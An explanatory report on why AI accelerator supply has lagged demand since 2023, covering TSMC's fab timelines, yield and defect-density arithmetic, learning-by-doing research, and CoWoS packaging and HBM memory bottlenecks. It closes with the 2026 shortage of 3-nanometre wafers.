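# Why AI chip supply lags demand: factories, process ramps and customers

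## How a chip order becomes chips, and why yield rises with volume

An AI accelerator is a processor for the repetitive arithmetic behind modern AI models. Data centres use accelerators by the tens of thousands to train models and run them for users. Outside China, almost all accelerators come from a short chain of firms: a designer such as Nvidia, a contract manufacturer that is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and one of three memory makers. Since 2023 customers have wanted more accelerators than these firms can deliver, and higher spending has narrowed the gap only slowly. On a call with analysts in July 2026, TSMC raised its capital budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, but its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand was still very big (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings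 Call*, 2026).

Part of the delay is the time it takes to turn an order into finished chips, which runs to years when it includes building a new factory. The rest comes from yield, the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work. A new factory on a new process makes many defective chips, and its engineers raise the yield largely by making more chips and finding out what went wrong. They need orders to do this, so a company cannot simply buy working capacity as it would buy a building.

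### Who does what

A chip designer draws the circuits and sells the finished product but owns no factory. A foundry owns the factories, called fabs, and makes other companies' designs. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in the 1970s and 1980s the industry was dominated by integrated firms, which designed, made, tested and sold their own chips. TSMC, which the Taiwanese government set up in 1987, offered to make chips for any company. Firms without fabs now account for roughly 90% of semiconductor companies and a third of the industry's revenue. They avoid the cost of a new fab, which Bown and Wang (2024) estimate is on the order of $20 billion, and the foundry can pool many customers' orders in one plant. Intel and Samsung still make their own chips and also make some for other companies.

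An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. A packager then mounts the processor and memory on a common base. TSMC also does this step for most accelerators, using a method called CoWoS. For much of 2023 to 2025, packaging and memory limited accelerator output more than the supply of processors did.

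The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest layers of a chip using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres in older machines. A fab without EUV has to build up the same fine pattern from several exposures, and each extra exposure adds operations and another chance of a defect.

### The steps, and how long each one takes

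Wei told analysts that it takes more than five years to develop a technology and a product for it, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production. For A14, TSMC's 1.4-nanometre generation, he gave five to seven years. The times below for design, tape-out, wafer processing and packaging are rules of thumb and vary a good deal with the chip.

| Step | Who does it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
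| Process development and test chips | Foundry, with toolmakers and early customers | Several years |
| Chip design | Chip designer | One to three years |
| Tape-out, masks and first samples | Designer and foundry | About half a year, and longer if the samples have a serious fault |
| Wafer processing | Foundry | Three to five months |
| Packaging and final test | Foundry or packager | One to two months |
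| New fab, where capacity is missing | Foundry, builders, toolmakers | Two to three years to build, two to three more to ramp |

A manufacturing process is a recipe of hundreds of operations, such as coating, printing, etching and cleaning, and science only partly explains why a given recipe works. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996) found in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* that many steps relied on art and know-how. A new process often combined unfamiliar equipment with an unfamiliar recipe, so finding the cause of a failure took considerable time. Their paper covered chips with features of about a third of a micron. The newest processes have a thousand operations or more, so finding the cause of a failure is probably no easier now.

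The foundry runs test chips to find out whether a recipe works. These often carry large arrays of memory cells because each cell has an address, which lets engineers locate failures. In July 2026 TSMC reported that an A14 test chip had come close to 90% on device performance, and that a 256-megabit memory array on it yielded close to 90%. TSMC plans risk production for 2027, in which early customers will run wafers on a process it has not finished qualifying. Volume production should follow in 2028.

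Chip designers start well before then. The foundry gives them a process design kit with rules on how narrow and how close together features may be, models of how the transistors will behave, and usually some ready-made building blocks. An early kit describes a process that is still changing, so designers redo parts of their work when a new version arrives.

The designer hands over the finished design in a step called tape-out. A mask shop then uses the design to make the masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one printing step. A full set for a leading process costs millions of dollars, probably tens of millions at the newest generations. The first samples then go through the whole factory like any other wafer. If they have a logic error, the designer corrects it, pays for at least some new masks and waits for new samples.

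Wafer processing takes months because each wafer goes through the same groups of machines dozens of times, once for each layer, and queues at many of them. A foundry that ramps a process has to fill the line with wafers for a whole cycle before it sells any, which raises its inventory. TSMC's inventory rose by seven days to 87 days in the second quarter of 2026, and its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, attributed the rise mainly to the start of N2, the company's 2-nanometre generation.

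The foundry tests every chip on the finished wafer, then a saw cuts the wafer into individual chips, called dies. The good dies go to packaging, where mistakes are expensive because one bad joint can ruin a working processor and the memory stacks around it.

For an existing design at a fab with free capacity, all this adds up to about four to seven months from order to finished chip. When no capacity is free, the wait becomes years. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, a newsletter report on the company's previous call, quotes Wei as saying that a fab takes two to three years to build and that ramping up production takes another two to three. Developing the process, building the fab and ramping up take five to seven years in total, which leaves little room to do them in order. A foundry has to start building before it knows how well the process will yield, and often before customers have finished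 the designs the fab is meant to make.

### Why a design cannot simply move to another foundry

A designer whose foundry is full cannot send the same files to another foundry. The layout follows one foundry's design rules, and the chip's timing depends on that foundry's transistors. Both will differ at another foundry, even on a process with the same nanometre label, because the label no longer measures any feature of the chip. The designer would have to redo the physical layout, find versions of its licensed circuit blocks that work on the new process, verify everything again, buy new masks and wait for new samples. For a large chip, this probably takes a year or two and occupies engineers the designer would rather have working on its next product.

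Wei told analysts that a customer cannot switch processes as easily as a shopper switches stores. The customer has to understand the technology, try it on a test chip, and work with the foundry while it prepares capacity. He said this takes about five years. He had an obvious interest in giving a high number, since an analyst had just asked him about customers talking to Samsung and Intel, and the figure is for a new process with new capacity. Porting a chip to a process already in production should take much less time. But the customer still needs a foundry with free capacity, and a foundry may have free capacity because its yields are poor.

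Moving a chip design to a new process is easier within one foundry's family of processes, because the foundry can plan for the move. TSMC's A13 process, scheduled for 2029, shrinks A14's linear dimensions by 3%, which saves about 6% of the area. TSMC has kept A13's design rules backward compatible with A14 so that customers can reuse their circuit blocks.

Moving a process between plants is hard, even within one company. Appleyard and colleagues judged introducing a new process to be nearly as hard as transferring a mature one from one commercial plant to another. In the 1990s, Intel addressed the problem with a policy called "Copy EXACTLY!". As Intel (1998) described it, the volume plant copied the development plant's equipment, process flows, suppliers, clean room, training methods and even its plumbing. Copying this much suggests that Intel did not know which details mattered.

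### The arithmetic of yield

The number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer follows, to a good approximation, from

$$N = \frac{\pi d^2}{4S} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2S}}$$

where $d$ is the wafer's diameter and $S$ the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second takes away the incomplete dies round the edge, by dividing the circumference by the diagonal of a square die. This gives the gross dies, before any test.

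Yield depends on the defect density $D$, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Suppose that defects fall at random and independently of each other, and that a single one kills a die. A die of area $A$ then catches $A \times D$ defects on average, and under the Poisson distribution the chance that it catches none is

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

Yield falls exponentially with die area, so defects reduce the yield of large chips much more than that of small ones. The processor in Nvidia's H100 accelerator, made on a standard 300 mm wafer, has a die area of 814 mm², about eight times that of a 100 mm² phone processor.

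| | 814 mm² AI die | 100 mm² phone die |
|---|---|---|
| Gross dies per wafer | 63 | 640 |
| Working dies at 0.1 defects per cm² | 28 (44%) | 579 (90%) |
| Working dies at 0.5 defects per cm² | 1 (2%) | 388 (61%) |

Cutting defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the output of phone chips by about half and the output of AI chips about 26-fold, with the same machines and number of wafers. Assuming a wafer costs $20,000, the cost of a working phone die falls from about $52 to $35, and that of a working AI die from nearly $20,000 to about $700.

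By the same formula, a high yield on a small test array can correspond to a very low yield on an accelerator. A 256-megabit memory array at the newest dimensions covers perhaps 10 mm². A 90% yield on that area corresponds to roughly one defect per square centimetre, and at that density only about one in 5,000 of the 814 mm² dies would work. This is not a criticism of A14 two years before its volume production.

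Real yields differ from the Poisson formula partly because defects tend to cluster. When several defects land on one die, they ruin only that die, so the formula underestimates yield for big chips. A common correction, the negative binomial model, replaces the exponential with $(1 + AD/\alpha)^{-\alpha}$, where a small $\alpha$ means heavy clustering. With $\alpha = 3$, the AI die gives about 31 working chips at the lower defect density and 5 at the higher, compared with 28 and 1 under the Poisson formula.

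A die can also be free of defects and still fail because its transistors are too slow or leak too much current. According to Semiconductor Digest, a trade publication, fabs often understand these parametric losses less well than losses to particles. Wafers can also be lost before their dies are tested, and the share that gets through the factory is called line yield. Appleyard and colleagues point out that manufacturers of expensive chips sometimes scrap suspect wafers early, accepting a lower line yield in return for a higher die yield and less machine time spent on wafers that would have failed anyway.

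Designers can also get more chips from a wafer by selling dies that are partly defective. An accelerator consists largely of identical computing units, and a designer can promise fewer units than the die contains. Nvidia's H100 ships with 132 of the 144 units on its die switched on, so a die with a defect in one or two units can still be sold at full price, and worse ones can go into a cheaper model. Suppose that half of the 814 mm² is repeated units with enough spares that only a defect in the other half ruins the die. The area in the exponent then halves, and the number of working dies per wafer rises from 28 to about 42 at the lower defect density and from 1 to about 8 at the higher one. Eight chips per wafer is still a poor business when the mature process gives 42.

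New processes have therefore usually started with small chips. At 0.5 defects per cm², a phone processor is already profitable, and phone makers place very large orders for a launch on a fixed date each year. Apple's phone chips were among the first big products on both TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre generations. AI chip designers have tended to follow a year or more later, once defect density had fallen. Spare units, and splitting one large processor into several smaller dies, make it practical for AI designers to adopt a process earlier, and TSMC reports strong interest in its A14 process from both phone and AI customers.

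### How a fab learns, and why it needs customers to do it

Defect density falls when engineers find a cause of defects and remove it. At 0.1 defects per cm², a 300 mm wafer carries about 70 fatal defects, which may come from any of a thousand operations. Causes that affect every wafer show up at once, but rare ones take longer to find. If a fault affects one wafer in 200, a fab has to process about 600 wafers to have a 95% chance of seeing it, and one occurrence is rarely enough to identify the cause. Such a fault appears two or three times a month on a line that starts 500 wafers a month, but several times a day on a line that starts 30,000, so engineers there can compare the affected wafers with the rest.

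The mix of designs matters as well as the number of wafers. Test chips consist mostly of regular structures. A customer's product contains unusual layouts, such as dense wiring next to empty space or a shape that the design rules allow but nobody had tried, and some of these print badly or polish unevenly. Each new customer brings new layouts, which is a common argument for why a foundry with many customers should improve faster than a company that makes only its own chips. The argument is plausible, but the economic evidence for it is thin. Goldberg and colleagues have the best data on foundry orders, but their data don't show who placed them.

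Low volume also raises the cost of each wafer, because tools lose value whether or not they run. Suppose that $15 billion of a $20 billion fab goes on tools and that the owner writes them off over five years, or $3 billion a year. At 30,000 wafer starts a month (the number of wafers that enter production, the usual measure of capacity), the tool cost is about $8,300 per wafer. At a third of that volume, it is $25,000. These figures exclude silicon, chemicals, power and staff. Poor yield further raises the cost of each working chip.

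Even with very strong demand, TSMC expects the ramp of N2 to take three to four percentage points off its gross margin in the second half of 2026. Margins rise late in a process's life. The 3-nanometre generation started up in 2022, and TechSoda cites an analyst's estimate that its equipment will be fully written off by 2027. Huang said margins are generally very high after that point. Income from older processes therefore helps support the newest one through its low-margin years. A foundry without paid-off fabs and loyal customers has the same write-offs but little income to offset them, so it may have to cut back on the wafers that would have improved its yield.

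The same arithmetic makes foundries cautious about building. Wei said that he believes each customer's demand figure but that the total is inaccurate, and that TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres so that its chips do not end up in inventory. A foundry with too little capacity loses some sales and goodwill, while one with too much has several billion dollars a year in write-offs on idle machines.

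Who bears the cost of low yield depends on the contract. A foundry generally sells wafers, so the designer pays for the dead dies as well as the working ones. But contracts often set a minimum yield, below which the foundry replaces the wafer for free. Goldberg and colleagues cite a contract between TSMC and the chip firm Integrated Device Technology that set the minimum at 65% for the first 300 wafers. Their survey data also show high yields between 2005 and 2008. Buyers put every order from China, which made mostly older generations, in the top band of 76% to 100%, along with about 89% of orders from Taiwan, which was at the frontier.

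### What economists have measured

Economists call the fall in cost with experience learning by doing, and they usually write unit cost as

$$c = c_0 E^{\gamma}$$

where $E$ is cumulative output and $\gamma$ is negative. The learning rate is $1 - 2^{\gamma}$, the share by which cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. A $\gamma$ of −0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%. Studies differ mainly over what they count in $E$: a firm's own output of one product, its output of other products, or the output of its rivals.

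Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used quarterly shipments from 32 makers of DRAM, the standard memory chip of computers, covering seven generations between 1974 and 1992. Because they had no cost data, they inferred each firm's cost from the market price, its market share and an assumed response of demand to price, assuming that firms competed by choosing how much to produce. Costs fell by about 20% on average with each doubling of cumulative output. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one more, whether the rival was at home or abroad. But a typical firm's rivals together made more than three times as many chips as it did, so in total their production added more to its experience than its own did.

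Experience with one DRAM generation helped much with the next in only two of seven cases. Irwin and Klenow also tried adding a time trend to separate the effect of volume from that of time. The average learning rate barely moved, at 18%, but the rate for the 1-megabit generation fell from 18% to about 1%, and the rate for the 4-megabit generation jumped to over 31%. Volume and time rise together during a ramp, so their effects are often impossible to separate using data from a single generation. Their method also assumes that firms were not short of capacity. That was probably fair for most of the period, since they cite industry figures showing fab utilisation between 43% and 78% from 1978 to 1992. It would be a bad assumption for accelerators in 2026, when high prices may reflect scarcity more than cost.

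DRAM is also a commodity, whereas foundries make thousands of different designs. Goldberg and colleagues studied a market closer to TSMC's business, using 17,089 quarterly survey responses from chip designers between 2004 and 2019. The responses give prices, quantities and wafer characteristics for about a fifth of the wafers that such firms buy worldwide, excluding memory. The estimated learning rate depends heavily on what counts as experience. It is 4.49% if only a supplier's own output of one technology counts, 12.42% if its other technologies count too, and 22.32% if foreign foundries' output also counts. Even in the last estimate, a foundry learns about seven times as much from an extra wafer of its own as from one made abroad.

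Goldberg and colleagues infer from one pattern in prices that countries entering a technology late had learned from the leaders, through shared customers, toolmakers such as ASML, licences or engineers who changed jobs. Latecomers, such as China at 90 nanometres, started at lower prices than the leaders had, and their prices then fell more slowly. Subsidies in the first years would produce a similar pattern. Goldberg and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, but they note that all the follower countries in their data show the pattern, which makes an explanation specific to China unlikely.

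The estimates have also changed a lot between drafts. *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the first version, gives 3.4% for a single technology and 4.7% with a supplier's other technologies included. That version used data up to 2015. With four more years of data and a revised model, the second figure rose to 12.42%. Foundry costs seem to fall with experience, but no single rate seems reliable. The sample ends in 2019, the year TSMC first used EUV in volume production, so the estimates can't be applied directly to a 2-nanometre ramp. Prices may also be a weak guide to learning. Chung (2001) first estimated a learning curve from prices, got coefficients well outside the expected range, and turned to yield data instead.

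The Goldberg paper estimates that if suppliers had ignored the future value of experience when they set prices, Taiwan's chips would have cost about 9% more at the median, and its margins would have been 8.6 percentage points higher. Both effects are the largest of any country in the sample. TSMC appears to have given up profit early in a process's life to gain volume, although this is inferred from a pricing model, not observed directly.

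None of this shows that volume itself raises yield. Cumulative output is easy to count, but it rises alongside other things that could improve yield, such as experiments, new tools and new engineers. Irwin and Klenow say in a footnote that learning may need managers' attention as well as experience. They also cite a 1986 estimate, from a model fitted to market data, that Japanese and American makers of 16K memory chips both began in 1978 with yields of about 2%. By 1982 the Japanese had reached 39% and the Americans 26%, though Japan had the smaller market share. Irwin and Klenow's own tests found no sign that Japanese firms learned faster, so this is weak evidence, but the gap would be hard to explain if only output mattered.

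Hatch and Mowery (1998) studied manufacturing yields in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* and found that the learning curve came from deliberate work to raise yield and cut cost, and was not a by-product of volume. Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, likewise treats learning in chip plants as a deliberate activity. On this view, engineers learn by experimenting on wafers, so a fab that runs many wafers with too few engineers will mainly end up with many bad ones.

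Hatch and Mowery also found that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the building where they work, and is lost when the process moves to a manufacturing plant. Companies did better with new processes when they had a dedicated development facility, when it was close to the factory, and when both used the same equipment. These findings fit Intel's practice of copying everything, and suggest that a new site an ocean away from the engineers who developed the process is at a disadvantage.

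They also found that learning on existing processes suffered when a new process drew scarce engineers away to debug it. A foundry that responds to a shortage by starting several fabs and a new process generation at the same time has to staff them all from the same pool of people, which will slow learning on the lines that are supposed to ease the shortage in the meantime.

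## Packaging and memory: the parts that limited AI chips from 2023 to 2025

A working processor die still needs memory and packaging before it is an accelerator. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, its main product of 2025, pairs two large processor dies with eight stacks of HBM3E, the HBM generation of that year. The number of Blackwells that Nvidia can ship in a month is therefore the smallest of three numbers:

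$$\text{accelerators} = \min\left(\frac{\text{good processor dies}}{2},\ \frac{\text{HBM stacks}}{8},\ \text{packages}\right)$$

Suppose Nvidia gets 10,000 processor wafers with 30 good dies each, a million HBM stacks, and 6,000 packaging wafers with room for 16 accelerators each. If each accelerator uses two dies and eight stacks, there are enough dies for 150,000 accelerators, enough memory for 125,000 and enough packaging for 96,000, so Nvidia ships 96,000. More processor wafers would only add to the unpackaged dies. If packaging capacity rises by 30%, output rises to just under 125,000, and then memory becomes the limit.

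### How CoWoS joins processors to memory

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly. The processor and memory have to sit very close together because so many wires run between them. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections, compared with 64 on a standard server memory module, so eight stacks need more than 8,000 data wires. The substrate, the laminate of plastic and copper at the base of a package, has wires that are too coarse for this. CoWoS therefore puts a thin layer with much finer wires, the interposer, between the chips and the substrate. In the original version, the steps are roughly these:

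1. TSMC makes interposers on a 300 mm silicon wafer. It etches deep holes, fills them with copper, and prints fine wiring on top. The copper-filled holes, called through-silicon vias, carry power and signals down to the substrate. The interposer usually has no transistors, so older lithography machines can print it.
2. The foundry and the memory maker test the processor dies and HBM stacks and discard those that fail.
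3. A machine places the good dies and stacks on the interposer wafer, lining up many thousands of tiny solder bumps. Heat melts the solder, and resin fills the gaps.
4. TSMC grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper vias show, adds larger solder bumps there, and saws the wafer into modules.
5. TSMC or an outside packager solders each module to a substrate, fits a lid and tests the finished accelerator.

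Silicon and plastic expand by different amounts when heated, so a large package tends to warp as it cools, which can break the joints near its corners. TSMC seems to have this under control. Chen (2026) reports a yield above 98% in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*. At a 2% loss, every hundred Blackwell packages waste about four processor dies and sixteen memory stacks.

The interposer became a limit as accelerators grew. A lithography machine can print at most 858 mm² in one exposure, the reticle limit, so a larger interposer must combine several exposures. According to the market research firm TrendForce, cited in 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI晶片封裝突破光罩極限 CoWoS-L穩居先進封裝主流至2028年*, CoWoS-S, the original version, can hold two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. Larger designs need CoWoS-L, which embeds small silicon bridges in the interposer to carry the densest wiring. Nvidia and AMD already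 use it for their accelerators.

Larger packages also use up packaging wafers faster. Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC was producing packages five times the reticle limit and planned to reach nine and then fourteen times, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. A 300 mm wafer has the area of about 82 reticle fields, but large squares fit a round wafer badly. If the interposers are square, about twelve fit on a wafer at five fields each, five at nine fields, and only two at fourteen, so the area used falls from about 60 fields to 45 and then 28. This is a reason to build packages on rectangular panels, as TSMC plans to do with a method called CoPoS. Wafers per month, the usual measure of CoWoS capacity, is therefore a poor guide to the number of accelerators.

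### Why HBM uses so many wafers

An HBM stack is a tower of DRAM dies, usually eight or twelve in HBM3E, on top of a base die that handles traffic to the processor. The memory maker etches vias through each DRAM die, thins the wafers to a few hundredths of a millimetre, tests the dies and stacks the good ones with solder bumps between them. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 connections, each running at a little over 9 gigabits a second, and moves about 1.2 terabytes a second in total. The next generation, HBM4, has twice as many connections and would move about 2.8 terabytes a second if each ran at the 11 gigabits a second that Nvidia wants.

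Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. One reason is that vias, the wide interface and the circuits that feed it take up space that an ordinary die would use to store data. The other is that layers can fail during stacking, and one bad layer usually ruins the whole stack. If each layer has a 96% chance of surviving, only 61% of twelve-layer stacks work. If an HBM die also stores 55% as many bits per square millimetre as an ordinary one, the wafer area needed per bit is 1/(0.55 × 0.61), or about three times as much. These percentages are illustrative, and real values vary by maker and generation.

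Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4. HBM4 has twice as many connections, which take up more area, and they run faster, so more stacks fail the speed test. Designers are also putting more memory on each accelerator. Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, carries 50% more HBM, and Rubin Ultra should carry about four times as much as Rubin.

### What limited output in 2025

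Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated how much of each input the four largest accelerator designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025. It inferred the number of chips each sold from company revenue and analysts' reports, and added the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in inventory. It then converted these numbers into wafers and memory using die sizes, yields and the number of packages per CoWoS wafer.

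The supply estimates had to account for production time, because a processor die leaves the fab about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships and is packaged about eight weeks before shipment. The processors in accelerators sold in 2025 therefore came from wafers made between about September 2024 and August 2025. Epoch AI estimated logic supply by dividing TSMC's revenue by estimated wafer prices, and took the size of the HBM market from Micron. Epoch AI ran the calculation many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs and reported the median.

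| Input | Supply for 2025 accelerators | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic (3 to 5 nm) | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers | About 12% |
| HBM | About $31.6 billion | Over 90% |
| CoWoS | 580,000 to 625,000 wafers | Over 90% |

Epoch AI concludes that CoWoS and HBM were the main bottlenecks. Doubling accelerator output would have required another 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers. Phone and PC chips were using those wafers, and TSMC could have shifted some of that capacity to accelerators over time. But accelerators already used nearly all of the CoWoS and HBM supply, so little of either could be taken from other products.

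The evidence of a shortage is stronger for packaging than for memory. Epoch AI compared CoWoS use with estimated capacity, so a share above 90% means the lines were close to full. For HBM, it compared the four designers' purchases with the size of the market. Few other products use HBM, so these companies would have bought most of it even in a glut. SK Hynix gave better evidence of a memory shortage in May 2024, when it said its HBM was sold out for that year and almost sold out for 2025.

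The 12% figure probably also makes logic look more plentiful than it was. It pools 3, 4 and 5 nm wafers, but Nvidia could not put a 4 nm design on a 3 nm line, and Apple and others had already reserved much of the capacity. TSMC described both its wafer fabs and its packaging lines as very tight for AI on its October 2025 call, according to StatementDog's summary, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

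### How fast CoWoS capacity grew

CoWoS was a small business when demand for AI chips took off in early 2023. That September, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the AI chip shortage was really a shortage of CoWoS. He said TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs and that expansion should ease the problem within a year and a half, or by early 2025. TSMC expanded quickly, but in October 2025 it was still trying to close the gap between supply and demand for 2026.

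TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so all the figures below are outside estimates. The later ones come from Taiwanese press reports cited in TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) and from estimates by the bank UBS reported in 聯合新聞網's *ASIC、CPU推動CoWoS產能擴張 瑞銀按讚11台廠* (2026).

| End of year | TSMC, wafers a month | All suppliers, wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | | Epoch AI |
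| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | 130,000 | 160,000 | TecnoAndroid; UBS |
| 2027 (forecast) | 180,000 | 270,000 | UBS |
| 2028 (forecast) | 260,000 | | TecnoAndroid |

Other estimates differ a good deal. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry figures of over 106,000 wafers a month for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. By any of these estimates, TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose at least sixfold in three years.

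Packaging can grow this fast because it needs no EUV machines and much less equipment than a leading-edge fab. TSMC plans to spend 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital budget, or roughly $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) puts the wait for packaging tools at seven to nine months or more, while a fab takes two to three years to build.

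### Samsung's long wait for Nvidia's approval

TSMC could add packaging capacity mainly by buying tools, but HBM was harder to expand. Samsung had been the world's largest DRAM maker for three decades, and Nvidia wanted another supplier to add volume and reduce its dependence on SK Hynix. In February 2024 Samsung announced a twelve-layer HBM3E stack and planned to start mass production within months. But Nvidia buys memory only after it passes qualification tests, and the twelve-layer stack took about a year and a half to pass.

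During qualification, the customer checks that sample stacks keep their speed and stay within power and temperature limits beside a hot processor, and that later batches behave like the first. If the stacks fail, the maker may have to adjust the stacking process or redesign the DRAM die. A new die has to be fabricated, stacked and packaged with a processor before the customer can test it, so each attempt probably takes half a year or more.

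In May 2024 the press reported that Samsung's HBM had failed Nvidia's tests because of heat and power consumption. Samsung disputed this, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June that the memory had not failed any test but that the engineering was unfinished. That October Samsung apologised to investors for weak results and admitted a delay in selling HBM3E to a major customer. In January 2025 Huang said Samsung would need a new design, though he was confident it would succeed. Later that month the press reported that Nvidia had approved an eight-layer version. According to South Korean press reports, the twelve-layer version passed Nvidia's tests in September 2025, about a year after SK Hynix began mass-producing its own.

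Neither company has published the test results, so the cause remains uncertain. Some analysts blamed Samsung's stacking method, which puts a film between the dies and bonds them with heat and pressure. SK Hynix melts the solder in the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with liquid resin, which it says carries heat away better. In early 2024 analysts estimated that Samsung's yield on the previous generation, HBM3, was between 10% and 20%, compared with 60% to 70% at SK Hynix. Huang's remark about a new design suggests that the DRAM die was also part of the problem.

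Samsung sold HBM3E to other customers, including AMD, but Nvidia was by far the largest buyer, and without its orders Samsung had less production to learn from. In early 2025 SK Hynix overtook Samsung in DRAM revenue for the first time. Samsung appears to have recovered with HBM4. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues judged that Samsung and SK Hynix were closer to Nvidia's speed targets than Micron, which had qualified its HBM3E well before Samsung did.

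### Packaging and memory in late 2026

Sources disagreed on whether packaging still limited output in 2026. According to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, TSMC's management said in January that its own wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI. In March Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as tight but easing. They thought the shortage had moved to 3 nm wafers and that TSMC was limiting its packaging investment, since packaging lines are useless without dies to package. But on TSMC's July call Wei said packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

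An analyst had asked Wei about EMIB-T, a rival packaging method from Intel, so he had a reason to make Intel's orders sound like overflow. But he also said he welcomed the competition because it would help customers get TSMC's wafers into packages, and TSMC makes most of its money on wafers. He would have had little reason to welcome a rival unless packaging was holding back wafer sales. Both accounts could also be true for different products. Blackwell, which Chiam and colleagues expected to outsell Rubin in 2026, uses an older process than 3 nm, so packaging could have limited its output while wafers limited Rubin's. Wei said that TSMC moves money between wafer production and packaging as bottlenecks shift.

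Pressure on packaging also grew during the year because server processors began to need similar packaging and testing became slower. Tom's Hardware reported that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Nvidia's previous generation, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Wei said that testers were in short supply and that TSMC had to spend more on them.

*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in mid-September that TSMC's 3nm and 2nm processes and its CoWoS packaging were still in short supply. In October, TSMC said it would ensure enough CoWoS capacity for its customers, according to *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) cites an October report in Taiwan's *China Times* that TSMC was planning to raise CoWoS prices by 10%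 to 20%. TSMC had not confirmed the increase.

TSMC's packaging lines will probably stay full through 2027. *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* (聯合新聞網) reports that the research firm DIGITIMES expects demand for 2.165 million TSMC CoWoS wafers that year. If its capacity grows steadily from 130,000 wafers a month to 200,000 over the year, TSMC can process about 1.98 million, 9% too few. If capacity reaches 227,000, the shortfall is about 1%. DIGITIMES expects some server processor orders to go to the packaging companies ASE and Amkor, whose output of CoWoS-like packages would rise to 5.5 times its 2026 level.

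The memory shortage looks harder to fix. HBM has taken most of the new DRAM wafer capacity, leaving less for phones, PCs and ordinary servers, and prices have risen sharply. By March 2026 profit margins on ordinary DRAM had approached or passed those on HBM, so memory makers had lost their main reason to switch more wafers to HBM. Chiam and colleagues expect that accelerator designers will have to pay more for extra HBM, probably in contracts for 2027. In July Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, which compares with 67.7% at TSMC.

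Weak sales of phones and PCs would free some memory capacity for HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would release DRAM equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But HBM needs about three times the wafer capacity per bit, so the wafers behind that DRAM could meet only a little over a quarter of that demand. Chiam and colleagues forecast a smaller fall, of 10% to 15%, and think memory makers have already allowed for it.

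## TSMC's 3-nanometre shortage of 2026

Blackwell's processor dies are made on a 4 nm process, a refinement of TSMC's 5 nm generation. Its successor, Rubin, uses N3, TSMC's 3 nm process. Google, Amazon and AMD moved their accelerators to N3 at about the same time, and Apple and other phone chip designers were already using much of its capacity. In 2026 the shortage therefore spread from packaging and memory to processor wafers.

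### How the accelerators ended up on one process

N3 entered volume production at the end of 2022. The first version had yield problems and cost too much for the density it offered, according to Chiam and colleagues of the research firm SemiAnalysis. N3E, a later version with far fewer EUV layers, was cheaper and attracted more customers. Until 2025 most of them (Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel) made phone and PC chips.

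AI chip designers moved to N3 once it had matured, as they had with earlier generations. Google was early, with its TPU v7 accelerator in production on N3E during 2025, and the next TPU also uses N3. Amazon began producing Trainium3 wafers in early 2026, for delivery mostly in the second half of the year. Nvidia increased production of Rubin over the same months. AMD uses N3 for its MI350 accelerator and for the supporting dies of the MI400, whose compute dies use N2.

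Each accelerator also adds demand for other N3 chips. Nvidia's Vera, the general-purpose processor (CPU) in Rubin systems, uses N3, as do the switches that connect the accelerators and some of the chips that drive optical links. TSMC also uses N3 to make base dies for HBM stacks.

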